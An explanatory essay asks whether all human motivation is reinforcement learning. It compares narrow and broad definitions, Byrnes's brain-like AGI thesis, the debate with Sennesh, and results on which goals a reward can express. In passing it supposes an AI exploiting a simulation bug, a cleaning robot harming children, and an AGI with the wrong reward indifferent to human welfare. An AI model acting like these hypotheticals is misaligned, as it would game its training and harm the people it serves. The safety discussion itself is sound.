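# Is all human motivation reinforcement learning? Broad and narrow definitions, and what they mean for reward functions

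## Rewards, values and the claim in dispute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning to act from signals that measure how good an outcome was, without being told which action was right. A child who touches a hot stove and then avoids it has learned this way, as has a program that gets good at chess by playing thousands of games with only each game's result as feedback. Psychologists had the idea first, and computer scientists later turned it into a family of mathematically precise algorithms. A major question spanning both fields is whether everything people want, from lunch to justice, comes from this kind of learning.

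Some researchers think all human motivation is reinforcement learning (RL). Others think this is false, or true only because its defenders define RL so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. In the narrow sense, RL means the algorithms now called RL in machine learning, which usually receive reward from an environment and are designed to maximise a discounted sum of it. In the broad sense, it means any learning in which good or bad results make the behaviour that led to them more or less likely, wherever the signal comes from. Both sides use vocabulary from the narrow sense.

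### The parts of an RL system

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action, and gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* is the rule that computes the reward.

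One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. It gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. From these rewards alone, the robot has to learn when to search, when to wait and when to go home and recharge.

The quantity it tries to make large is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

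G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an endless series of rewards can have a finite value.

The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. Reward and value often differ. Recharging earns the can-collecting robot no reward, but a full battery has a high value because it lets the robot collect cans later. Agents choose by value because it takes the future into account. Sutton and Barto write that "Without rewards there could be no values", since value is defined as expected future reward.

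Nobody hands the agent its values, so it has to estimate them. It could wait until the end of a task, add up what it got and correct its estimates then. *Temporal-difference learning* corrects them at every step instead, by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed one that arrives a moment later. The gap between the two is the *prediction error*:

error = reward + γ × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for the present state)

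The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new information. The fraction is the *learning rate*.

Suppose a robot estimates the value of its current state at 2. It acts, picks up one can for a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose value it estimates at 5. With a discount rate of 0.9, a better-informed estimate for the state it just left is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The error is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. If the same thing happens again and the estimate for the next state hasn't changed, the estimate rises to 2.665, and further repetitions move it closer to 5.5.

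Only 1 of that 5.5 came from the reward function, and the other 4.5 came from another learned estimate. A state can therefore become attractive even if the agent never receives a reward there, as long as it leads to states that lead to reward. Over many updates, the attraction can spread to states many steps before the reward. But it still depends on there being a reward somewhere. If the reward function returns 0 everywhere, the true value of every state is 0. Mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy and under standard conditions on the learning rate, this method converges to the true values, so any attractions the agent started with would fade away.

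An agent can do all of this without knowing how its environment works. *Model-free* methods learn by trial and error alone. *Model-based* methods add a model that predicts which state and reward would follow from a given action. They use it to plan, which means comparing possible futures before experiencing any of them. For example, a person who keeps their hand out of a fire without ever having put it in one is using a model.

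Sutton and Barto's textbook counts reward as part of the agent's environment, even though they accept that animals compute their rewards inside their own bodies. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so the boundary between the two is the limit of the agent's control rather than the surface of its body. This convention causes problems when the agent is an animal. Steven Byrnes, whose thesis appears below, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh have disagreed about, among other things, whether a signal that the brain makes for itself should be called a "reward".

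### Reward functions, utility functions and goals

In economics and decision theory, a *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that summarises what an agent prefers. It describes the preferences an agent already has, while a reward function helps form them by supplying the signal that drives learning. The agent's *goals* are what it is actually trying to bring about, framed in concepts it has learned. For example, someone may badly want to get out of debt. Presumably no gene refers to debt, so if reward produced that desire, it did so through years of learning about money, shame and letters from the bank.

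The textbook's wording makes the three easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of an RL problem and that maximising total reward is the agent's sole objective. That is right as a description of the problem, but it does not settle what an agent wants after an algorithm has trained it on that problem. A few pages earlier, they warn that failing to separate the problem from the methods for solving it leads to many confusions. Assuming that the trained agent wants the objective stated in the problem is a good example.

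Vladimir Mikulik, a writer on AI alignment, summed up the point in the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward". Byrnes discusses it in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. In model-free RL, he writes, the network may or may not develop foresighted planning, and if it does, the goal of that planning may or may not match the reward function. In the model-based RL that interests him, the designers build the planning in, so the agent certainly plans, but he argues that the slogan still applies. One reason is that such a planner looks for futures with a high *estimated* value, and the estimates come from the agent's past. They can be wrong about a new situation, or assign high value to something that merely used to accompany reward.

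### Byrnes's thesis

Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, holds that all human motivation is reinforcement learning (RL). In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces a revision of his online series, he proposes that the human brain runs a form of model-based RL that nobody has yet invented for machines. Its reward function consists of a long list of *innate drives*, also called primary rewards, such as that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. All human desires, including "higher" ones such as those for compassion and justice, "come directly or indirectly from that reward function".

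The word "indirectly" is important here. Byrnes supposes that some innate drives, especially social ones (he has proposed two, called Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward), start a course of learning that ends, in many people, with a desire for justice. He does not suppose that the genome contains a drive for justice as a philosopher would define it. He applies the same account to someone on hunger strike for freedom. The striker may feel the wish to eat as an intruder and the wish for freedom as their deepest self, but on Byrnes's view both wishes trace back to innate drives, which conflict in this case.

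Byrnes bases this on a division of the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and some other regions, and by his estimate makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He holds that it learns *from scratch*, meaning that its outputs are useless at the start of life and everything it comes to know comes from experience. This is a much stronger claim than that the brain is plastic. Plasticity only means that something in the brain can change and stay changed, and Byrnes points out that almost any algorithm stores variables that change.

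The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies the circuits there fairly closely, and they run reflexes, release hormones and compute the reward signals that train the rest of the brain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher sympathetic to the scheme, explains that these signals cannot simply track survival and reproduction, because an animal killed by a danger can't learn to avoid it. Instead, evolution produced rewards for things that tend to help, such as warmth, food, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species. For example, young squirrels attend to acorns, and human infants to faces and voices.

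Suppose a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires and feels ashamed. The steering part has no concept of a colleague or of science, so it is hard to see how it could punish her for an event it cannot recognise.

Byrnes's answer is a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering part. An assessor begins with connections from many neurons in the learning part. When an innate trigger sets off a reaction, such as crying or goosebumps, the connections that helped predict it survive and the useless ones weaken. Eventually, a thought alone can set off the prediction. The steering circuits receive that prediction as an input and can issue a reward or punishment in response. In Byrnes's picture, the genome can therefore attach a reward to a learned idea without containing the idea, and reward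 can depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens to them.

Something like this seems to occur in songbirds. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or strays further from it, and the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's brain computes a reward by comparing its own output with a learned memory, and turns this process down when the social setting changes. This makes Byrnes's mechanism believable, but a bird's song is very different from a sense of justice, and the essay itself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

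### The case for tracing every desire to the steering part

Byrnes offers several arguments, and they vary in strength.

One argument is a regress. If we ask why the hunger striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, any answer of the form "because freedom leads to something else" invites the same question about the something else. Eventually something has to feel good or bad in itself, and Byrnes concludes that an innate drive must be responsible. The regress shows that some desires are basic, but not that the basic ones are innate, because a desire acquired at twenty could end the questions just as well. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a rival view of this kind, on which reward is the satisfaction of goals that people have acquired and now hold for their own sake.

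Byrnes's argument from AI is more rigorous. MuZero is a game-playing program that learns by model-based RL in the narrow sense. If its reward function always returns 0, he writes, it will produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. The arithmetic of the value function supports him, because without any reward there is no value to learn. But this is a fact about one class of algorithms, and the two sides disagree about whether the brain belongs to that class.

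Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and social behaviour, and Byrnes expects the same in humans. Asterisk adds two findings. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits in mice through which isolation produces an unpleasant state that drives the animals to seek company. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution wired those regions in detail and left the cortex to learn. The loneliness result is the most useful, because an unpleasant state that an animal works to escape is close to punishment in the RL sense. Cells that control a behaviour might only be running a reflex, and a region full of reflexes would also need many cell types.

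Finally, Byrnes appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He argues that without the steering part, the cortex could only learn to predict its inputs, and predictions are only statements about what is. He grants that not everyone accepts the law. He also assumes that the cortex starts with no motives of its own, which many people reject. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch, since they hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules.

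de Font Reaulx raises a different sort of objection to the view that reward is innate, which the slides call nativism. If all motivation is the expectation of reward, then science and love become mere means of setting off the brain's primary reinforcers. This would be a serious charge against anyone who said that people *pursue* reward. Byrnes's thesis is about where desires come from, and the gap between reward and goal leaves him room to say that a mother whose love grew out of innate drives wants her child to be well, and not the signal.

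### Three questions that run together

Much of the argument about whether "motivation is RL" goes badly because people are answering different questions.

What counts as RL depends on how the term is defined. Two neuroscientists could agree about every cell in the hypothalamus and still disagree over whether to call the result RL, because one means maximizing a discounted sum of rewards and the other means any learning from good and bad outcomes, as when a child learns not to touch a hot stove. No experiment can settle that disagreement, but some definitions are still better than others, and one that every possible creature would meet is worthless.

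Whether human motives fit the definition of RL is a factual question only once that definition is fixed. Byrnes means RL in the broad sense. He describes the brain's algorithm as a variation that nobody has invented yet, so evidence that the brain departs from textbook RL does not by itself refute him. A desire that does not derive from innate reward, even indirectly, would count against him. The more indirect the connections he allows, the harder such a desire is to find, which is why his critics suspect that the thesis is empty.

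The third question is what this means for building artificial agents, and it is the reason Byrnes cares about the other two. He writes that if programmers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) modeled on the brain, its source code will have a slot for the reward function, and they can put whatever they like in it. The wrong code would produce an agent with a callous indifference to human welfare, and he says nobody yet knows what the right code is.

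That worry applies whether or not the theory of the brain is right. Engineers already write reward functions for RL agents in the narrow sense, and would have to choose them well even if human compassion turned out to have nothing to do with reward. A complete list of human drives would not be enough to build a kind machine, since the same drives might have different results in an agent with a different body and upbringing. A reply in the comments on Byrnes's *Reward function design* distinguishes designing a reward function from designing an AGI's motivation. A programmer writes the reward function, and the agent develops its motivation by learning from it.

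## Narrow and broad definitions of reinforcement learning

The oldest idea behind the term RL is the *law of effect*, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed around the start of the twentieth century. It says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if a satisfying result followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. For example, a cat that happens to escape a box by pressing a lever will press it sooner next time. This is RL in the broad sense. The law involves no numbers or total to maximise, and it doesn't specify which part of the animal, or of the world, sorts results into good and bad.

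Sutton and Barto's informal definition requires more than the law of effect. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, an essay on terminology for AI safety work, quotes them as defining RL as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal". An animal can obey the law of effect without coming close to maximizing its reward. A rat that finds a lever that gives one pellet will press it more and more, and may never try the lever beside it that gives five. The rat's behavior fits Thorndike's law, but by the textbook's standard the rat has found a poor solution to its problem.

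How much the textbook definition covers depends on what counts as an action. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* proposes to include mental actions, such as forming or updating a representation. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer, then becomes a special case of RL. Barto wrote that anyone can convert a supervised task into an RL task. For example, a program that labels photographs could receive a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

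The conversion works, but it loses information. Suppose the program has 1,000 labels to choose from and calls a fox a wolf. Supervised training supplies the answer "fox", while a reward of 0 only rules out "wolf" and leaves 999 possibilities. The loss is greater for a language model in *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that one token can give the model at most about 16 bits of information, the amount needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit.

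The broad definition is legitimate, but it groups together kinds of learning that work very differently. The essay uses it deliberately, because its author wanted one word for every technique that depends on concrete numerical feedback. The author acknowledges that hardly anyone else uses "RL" so broadly.

In the narrow sense, RL is whatever AI researchers currently publish under that label, and Byrnes grants that the brain does not do RL by this standard. This definition changes as the field does. The algorithms have changed less than one might expect. PPO, which OpenAI introduced in 2017 and AI companies later used on language models, is a modest variation on a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. There has been more change in the source of the reward, which used to be a game's score, for instance. A commenter on Byrnes's post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points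 out that in language-model training the reward can now come from a second language model, which judges answers against a written specification or "constitution".

### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes's own definition lies between these. He gave it in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under a question from Leong (2024), in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, and he called it loose. The core cases of RL, for him, meet three conditions:

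- (A) The system's outputs can be better or worse.
- (B) Nobody has the right answer, even afterwards, for what any particular output should have been.
- (C) The system therefore has to explore, and to balance trying new things against repeating what has worked.

Founding a company is one of his examples. When a company fails, the founder knows that things went badly, but nobody can give her a list of the decisions she should have made. She can only try something different next time. Winning at video games, designing chips and controlling a body after an unexpected injury are similar.

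These conditions exclude many algorithms. Language-model pretraining fails (B) because the text contains the right next token, and image classifiers fail it because people have already labelled the pictures. A clustering algorithm has no better or worse outputs in the relevant sense. A route planner that searches a complete map fails (C) because it has nothing to explore.

Conditions (A) and (B) describe a task, while (C) describes what a learner has to do about it. This matters because "RL" can name either a problem or a method for solving one. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2020 that it names only a problem, and almost the most general one possible, because anyone who tries to formalise "being an entity that acts freely and wants things" ends up writing down RL. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their AI textbook that RL "might be considered to encompass all of AI". *Three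 seasons of RL* similarly distinguishes RL as a tool from RL as a framework, and under the framework all deployed machine learning counts as RL.

If RL is defined as a problem, the claim that humans face it is nearly trivial. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gureckis describes the problem as making good decisions through learning, and calls it a key aspect of almost all animal behaviour. But creatures can face a problem without using RL methods to solve it. A spider needs to catch flies, and some ways of building a web are better than others, yet it may build a good one by instinct. The claim that human motivation *is* RL therefore has almost no content unless "RL" refers to the method.

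Even when they are read as defining a method, Byrnes's three conditions don't require that evolution fixed what counts as better or worse. The rival view that de Font Reaulx describes, in which goals are acquired, could therefore satisfy all three. So Byrnes must argue both that the brain learns in this way and that the rewards it learns from are innate.

### The disagreement with Eli Sennesh

In December 2025 a reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asked Byrnes why neuroscientists believe that the brain runs on RL. He replied that the matter is controversial, and that much of the controversy is about how broadly to define RL. He then posted his notes on an argument that year with his friend Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, and warned that Sennesh did not necessarily endorse them.

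In *Eli Sennesh talks about bridging predictive coding and NeuroAI* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Sennesh said he was an undergraduate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst when the RL researcher Barto was there. He recalled, with some embarrassment, dismissing the AI around him as "all just heuristic search" and nothing like a mind. He later earned a doctorate in computer science, working with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University at the time of the interview.

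According to the notes, Sennesh dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" for two reasons. One is that it implies that reward comes from the environment, when the brain builds its reward from internal signals. The term does carry this implication. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes standard RL as maximising rewards "emitted from the environment", before switching to a reward that the agent computes from its own bodily needs. But the paper calls the result "homeostatic RL", and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also moves reward inside the body and keeps the name, so some researchers evidently agree with Sennesh about where reward comes from but still use the term.

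His other objection is that RL implies maximising an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. The alternative is to maximise the average reward per unit of time, and the two can recommend different choices. Suppose an animal can stay in a patch that yields 10 units of food now and 1 unit at every later step, or move to one that yields nothing now and 2 units at every later step. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying is worth 10 + 9 = 19 and moving is worth 0 + 18 = 18, so the animal should stay. In the long run, though, moving yields twice as much per step. (With a discount rate of 0.95, moving wins under both rules.)

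Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles*, built a model of behaviour around the long-run average. They chose it to fit how dopamine signals appear to average over time, and they cite evidence from neuroscience and ecology that animals making many kinds of decision maximise rewards minus costs, divided by time. This is a reasonable argument against discounting, but a weak one against using the word "RL". Most of the candidate algorithms they list come from the RL literature, including a model-based method for average rewards (Tadepalli and Ok, 1998). They also note that one of their cost functions is the negative of a reward function from an existing RL method.

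This supports the first of Byrnes's two reasons for keeping the term. He argues that if someone posted code for a brain-like algorithm on GitHub, AI researchers would all class it as RL, cover it in their RL textbooks and apply it to the usual RL tasks. Judging by how they already classify average-reward methods, he is probably right. His second reason is that psychologists used the term "reinforcement learning" long before programmers did. That gives him good grounds for using the term in its broad sense, but weaker grounds for placing reward functions and value functions inside the brain, since those concepts come from the narrow sense.

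As a compromise, Byrnes suggests that when he is talking to Sennesh he should replace "the brain's model-based RL system" with "the brain's Bellman-solving system". The *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of a state in terms of the value of whatever comes next. With discounting, it is:

value of this state = the best available total of (next reward + γ × value of next state)

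The version for averages drops γ and subtracts the long-run average from each reward:

value of this state = the best available total of (next reward − average reward + value of next state)

The phrase fits both versions and doesn't imply anything about where rewards come from, so it avoids both objections. It is also close to Sennesh's vocabulary, since his 2022 paper sets out to derive a "Bellman-optimal" controller. But it leaves out learning. A program that starts with a complete map and a complete list of rewards can solve the equation by calculation, without trying anything. This is a large omission, because Byrnes's thesis is about how people come to have their desires.

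The notes also leave out a disagreement in Sennesh's published work. In *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021) argue that the brain neither has nor needs a single reward centre. Each bodily system has a state in which it can best absorb a disturbance, and they propose to treat movement towards that state as "reward" and movement away from it as "cost". The brain can then compare a need for warmth with a need for sugar by how far each system is from its best state. They add that signals from a dedicated reward centre would not indicate which need they referred to.

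In the same paper, Sennesh and colleagues reserve the name RL for a special case of *stochastic optimal control*, the engineering of steering a system well under uncertainty. In this special case, the controller isn't given its objective in advance and has to learn it from samples. By that definition, the brain as Byrnes describes it is a clear case of RL, because the cortex starts with no information about what the hypothalamus and brainstem will reward and learns it by receiving rewards. Byrnes and Sennesh could therefore agree on a definition and still disagree about the anatomical question of whether the brain has a separate part that hands out reward. Even that disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Sennesh and colleagues allow that the brain might instead turn information about the body into a teaching signal for an RL system.

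### Does the label predict anything?

Sennesh complains that "RL" implies too much, but some people who replied to a question from Leong complained that it implies too little. Leong had asked whether training an AI with less RL would make it safer, at a given level of ability. The LessWrong user porby replied that the category is too wide for the question to have a useful answer.

porby asks the reader to imagine two ways of training a two-legged robot in simulation. In one, it gets a reward only if it climbs a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. In the other, it gets a reward at every step for placing each toe correctly. Both are RL. If the robot somehow learned from the distant reward alone, it might not walk at all, and might instead exploit an error in the physics simulation to launch itself across the world. The toe-by-toe reward leaves little room for such surprises. porby therefore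 wants to ask how freely the *optimizer*, the process that adjusts the program during training, can roam in ways that its designers did not intend.

Learning from a distant reward has limits in practice. A robot rewarded for reaching a mountain will never get there by flailing at random, so it will never receive the reward or learn from it. porby argues that every impressive success with a distant reward has relied on some other source of guidance, such as a powerful model of the world.

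Byrnes asked whether porby didn't count model-based systems like MuZero as real RL. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he himself doesn't. He argued that people must either exclude model-based RL or accept a definition so broad that the term is "basically-useless". Byrnes responded with his three conditions. They are a fair but limited answer to Wentworth, because they include model-based methods, which Byrnes considers central to the field, and still exclude pretraining, image classifiers and route planners.

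porby's point survives this, because a category can exclude many things and still reveal little about its members. "Animals that are not insects" leaves out most animal species, but the description won't help anyone guess what a given member eats. porby was happy to call MuZero RL. The trouble was that the label did not convey what porby most wanted to know, which is that the rules of the game hem MuZero in. However well it learns chess, it will not wander off and become a general superintelligence with strong preferences about paperclips.

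Byrnes replied that the label does predict something. When nobody has the right answers and a system has to explore, its behaviour will be hard to foresee. A language model fresh from pretraining will continue ordinary internet text in ordinary ways, but nobody can work out from MuZero's source code how it will play, except that it will probably play in ways that win. That prediction depends mostly on the reward function. AlphaZero, an earlier program from the same company, gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. Byrnes points out that if its programmers swapped the two numbers, the same code would become very good at losing.

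He also argued that an optimiser can be useful without being tightly guided. His example was human civilisation, which was structured enough to get things done, although no one could have predicted nuclear weapons from the architecture of the brain. porby did not disagree, and maintained only that safe use depends on knowing the scope of what a system optimises, even if its particular strategies are surprising. By the end, they mostly differed over which of two facts to emphasise.

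### The same five cases under each definition

The hardest case for the broad definition is an insect's leg. When the reader asked Byrnes how simple an organism can be and still use RL, he answered with a passage from *Evolution of Memory Systems*. It describes Horridge's experiment, which showed that headless cockroaches and locusts can learn from the results of their actions. Later researchers found that the nerve cord, or even a single isolated cluster of nerve cells, is enough for this learning.

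In a typical version, the experimenter runs fine wires into two legs from different animals. One of them, the master leg, hangs over salt water. Whenever it extends far enough to touch the surface, it completes a circuit and receives a shock, which stops when the leg bends. The other leg is *yoked* to it, so it is shocked at the same moments, whatever its own position. The experimenter then tests the two legs separately. The master leg bends enough to avoid the shock significantly more often than the yoked leg does.

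The yoked leg rules out the possibility that shocks simply make any leg bend, by irritating the nerves or stiffening the muscles. Both legs received the same shocks at the same times, but only the master leg's position determined when the shocks came, so the master leg must have learned from that link between position and shock.

The table applies each definition to this leg, with no brain attached, and to four other cases. A thermostat here means a device that switches the heating on below a fixed temperature and off above it.

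| What counts as RL | AlphaZero | Thermostat | Language-model pretraining | Image classifier | Insect leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that follows the law of effect | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sutton and Barto's definition, ordinary actions only | Yes | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Sutton and Barto's definition, mental actions included | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Whatever carries the label in AI today | Yes | No | No | No | No |
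| Byrnes's three conditions | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Optimal control with an objective learned from samples | Yes | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Solving a Bellman equation | Roughly | No | No | No | No evidence |
| RL with model-based methods excluded | No | No | No | No | Possibly |

Some of these entries need justification. Pretraining doesn't follow the law of effect, even though the model guesses a token and then does better next time. The training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the model would have guessed it, so the model learns from the right answer rather than from the results of its own behaviour. The leg is doubtful under the textbook definition because, although it learned to avoid a shock, nobody has shown that it maximises anything over time. AlphaZero fails the last test because it uses the rules of the game to look ahead, which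 makes it model-based. Excluding AlphaZero will surprise most people who work on RL.

Every definition excludes the thermostat because its rule never changes, even though it responds to cold and a cold room is in some sense a bad result. The law of effect also excludes the yoked leg, which received every shock but could not learn to avoid them. The broad sense excludes reflexes, fixed instincts and everything that animals learn by prediction alone, so it is an exaggeration to say that it excludes almost nothing.

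The broad sense has a different weakness, which is that even a leg can satisfy it, so showing that humans do reveals very little about them. It works well for psychologists who want to know whether an animal, from a locust to a child, has learned from the consequences of its actions. Mathematical results, including those on which motives a reward function can express, require the textbook definition because the proofs depend on its numbers and sums. The current label is enough for an engineer looking for working code. The widest reading, which includes mental actions, suits someone worried about every system that people train on a numerical score. Byrnes's conditions are better for predicting which of those systems will do things that nobody foresaw.

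For the claim about human motivation, Byrnes's conditions are the best of these, provided he adds that the rewards are innate. Together, these conditions exclude some ways of acquiring a desire. For example, a teenager might come to want a career in medicine only because everyone around her wants one, and her brain has learned to predict and copy what such people do. Other people's behaviour would have supplied the right answer, as the text does in pretraining, and no reward would have played a part. If people acquire some of their desires this way, not all human motivation is RL, even in a fairly broad sense. Byrnes would presumably reply that she copies the people she admires, and that their approval is the reward.

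## Can every motive be written as a reward?

If someone can find a reward behind any behaviour, then finding one behind the teenager's copying, such as the approval of the people around her, is no evidence about how she came to want a career in medicine. Computer scientists have worked out which motives can be written as rewards, and the answer depends on what "written as a reward" means.

### Two hypotheses about reward

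Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states it as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. The hypothesis is about what goals are, not how anyone acquires them.

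The words "single" and "expected" make this a strong claim. "Single" means that someone who cares about both her health and her children must be able to measure the two on one scale. "Expected" means that she must value a coin flip between a reward of 0 and a reward of 10 exactly as much as a certain reward of 5.

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the bolder claim in "Reward is Enough" that perception, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence are all ways of maximising reward. A set of McGill University lecture slides, *Reward is Enough*, reproduces their example of a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and social intelligence to bluff about their location so that other animals don't steal them. Sutton's definition of intelligence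 connects the two hypotheses. He told AIhub in 2021 that intelligence is "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If every goal is a reward to maximise, then being intelligent means being good at maximising reward.

The paper drew several replies. An essay in TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called its claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and his co-authors offered no specific evidence, only repeated assertions that known solutions are consistent with the claim. That complaint is fair for the squirrel example, which shows that a hungry squirrel would benefit from a good memory but not that the pursuit of food gave it one, since evolution could have built the memory in.

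Another example in *Reward is enough* is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and his co-authors expect it to learn to recognise dirty utensils and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that it could also destroy the utensils, the pets and the children. But a robot would have to be fairly intelligent to do this, so the objection is more a reason not to build the robot than a reason to reject the hypothesis.

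Glukhov's argument about people is more relevant. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, and a typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by honest work, yet people still innovate and commit crimes. A defender of reward can always add a sense of calling to the innovator's rewards, but Glukhov argues that nobody can then identify what the innovator is maximising. The low pay only shows that people do not maximise income, and neither Sutton nor Byrnes claims that they do. An agent can also learn from reward without maximising it, like the rat that never tries the better lever. Glukhov's objection that defenders can keep adding rewards until the account fits is much harder to answer.

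*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that reward drives intelligence but denies that it can be a single number. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and company, and these work at different speeds: an animal must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours or days. The paper concludes that no single signal could combine them. This doesn't follow, because a reward function can give pain a large weight immediately, let the weight of hunger grow by the hour, and still produce one number. It could combine Byrnes's long list of innate drives in the same way.

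Their mathematical point is better. A weighted sum of objectives can't represent every way of trading them off. In a *lexicographic* ordering, for example, one objective takes absolute priority and another only breaks ties. No choice of weights reproduces this in general.

### A reward for whatever the agent does

We can make the reward hypothesis true of any agent, whatever it does, by defining a reward function from its behaviour. The function returns 1 whenever the agent does what it actually does in that situation, and 0 whenever it does anything else. With a discount rate of 0.9, the agent's actual behaviour earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. No behaviour could earn more, so the agent maximises this reward perfectly.

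Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that always makes the same choice in the same state is optimal under some reward function. If expressing a task means only finding such a reward function, they write, the problem is "rather trivial". Behaviour that depends on the past can also be optimal under some reward function, if the reward may depend on the past too.

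A reward function that is written to match an agent's behaviour can fit any behaviour at all. One can be written for a man who spends every day counting blades of grass, for a man who bangs his head against a wall, and even for a thermostat, which never learns anything. Such a function can't explain the behaviour it was copied from, and it can't predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has observed it. If "all human motivation is RL" meant only that some reward function fits whatever people do, the claim would be true but uninformative.

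### A goal that no Markov reward can express

On a more demanding reading, a goal can be written as a reward only if some reward function makes the behaviours that meet the goal, and no others, come out best. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that sometimes no such function exists. Singh and Precup co-wrote both that paper and "Reward is Enough", which appeared the same year.

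Their proof concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step (its state, its action and sometimes the state that follows). This is the standard kind of reward in RL in the narrow sense. Even with only two states and two actions, some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward.

Imagine an editor with a book of two chapters, who can use British or American spelling in each. She doesn't mind which she uses, so long as the book is consistent. Let b₁ and a₁ be the rewards for British and American spelling in chapter one, and b₂ and a₂ the rewards in chapter two. The four possible books earn these totals:

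- All British: b₁ + γb₂
- All American: a₁ + γa₂
- British, then American: b₁ + γa₂
- American, then British: a₁ + γb₂

The totals for the two consistent books add up to b₁ + a₁ + γ(b₂ + a₂), and so do the totals for the two mixed books. The consistent books therefore can't both have higher totals than both mixed ones. If the consistent books tie for the best total, the mixed books must tie with them.

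This happens because optimal actions combine freely across states. If British spelling is an optimal choice in chapter one and American spelling is an optimal choice in chapter two, then a book that uses both is also optimal, because a Markov reward in chapter two can't depend on the editor's choice in chapter one. Changing the discount rate doesn't fix this. Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must take each action in exactly one of the two states. They also mention an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

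Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours, 200 at a time, in small artificial environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and this became more common as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

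Two changes would allow the editor's motive to be written as a reward. One is to include the spelling used in chapter one in the description of her state when she reaches chapter two. The reward can then be 1 for matching that spelling and 0 for not matching it.

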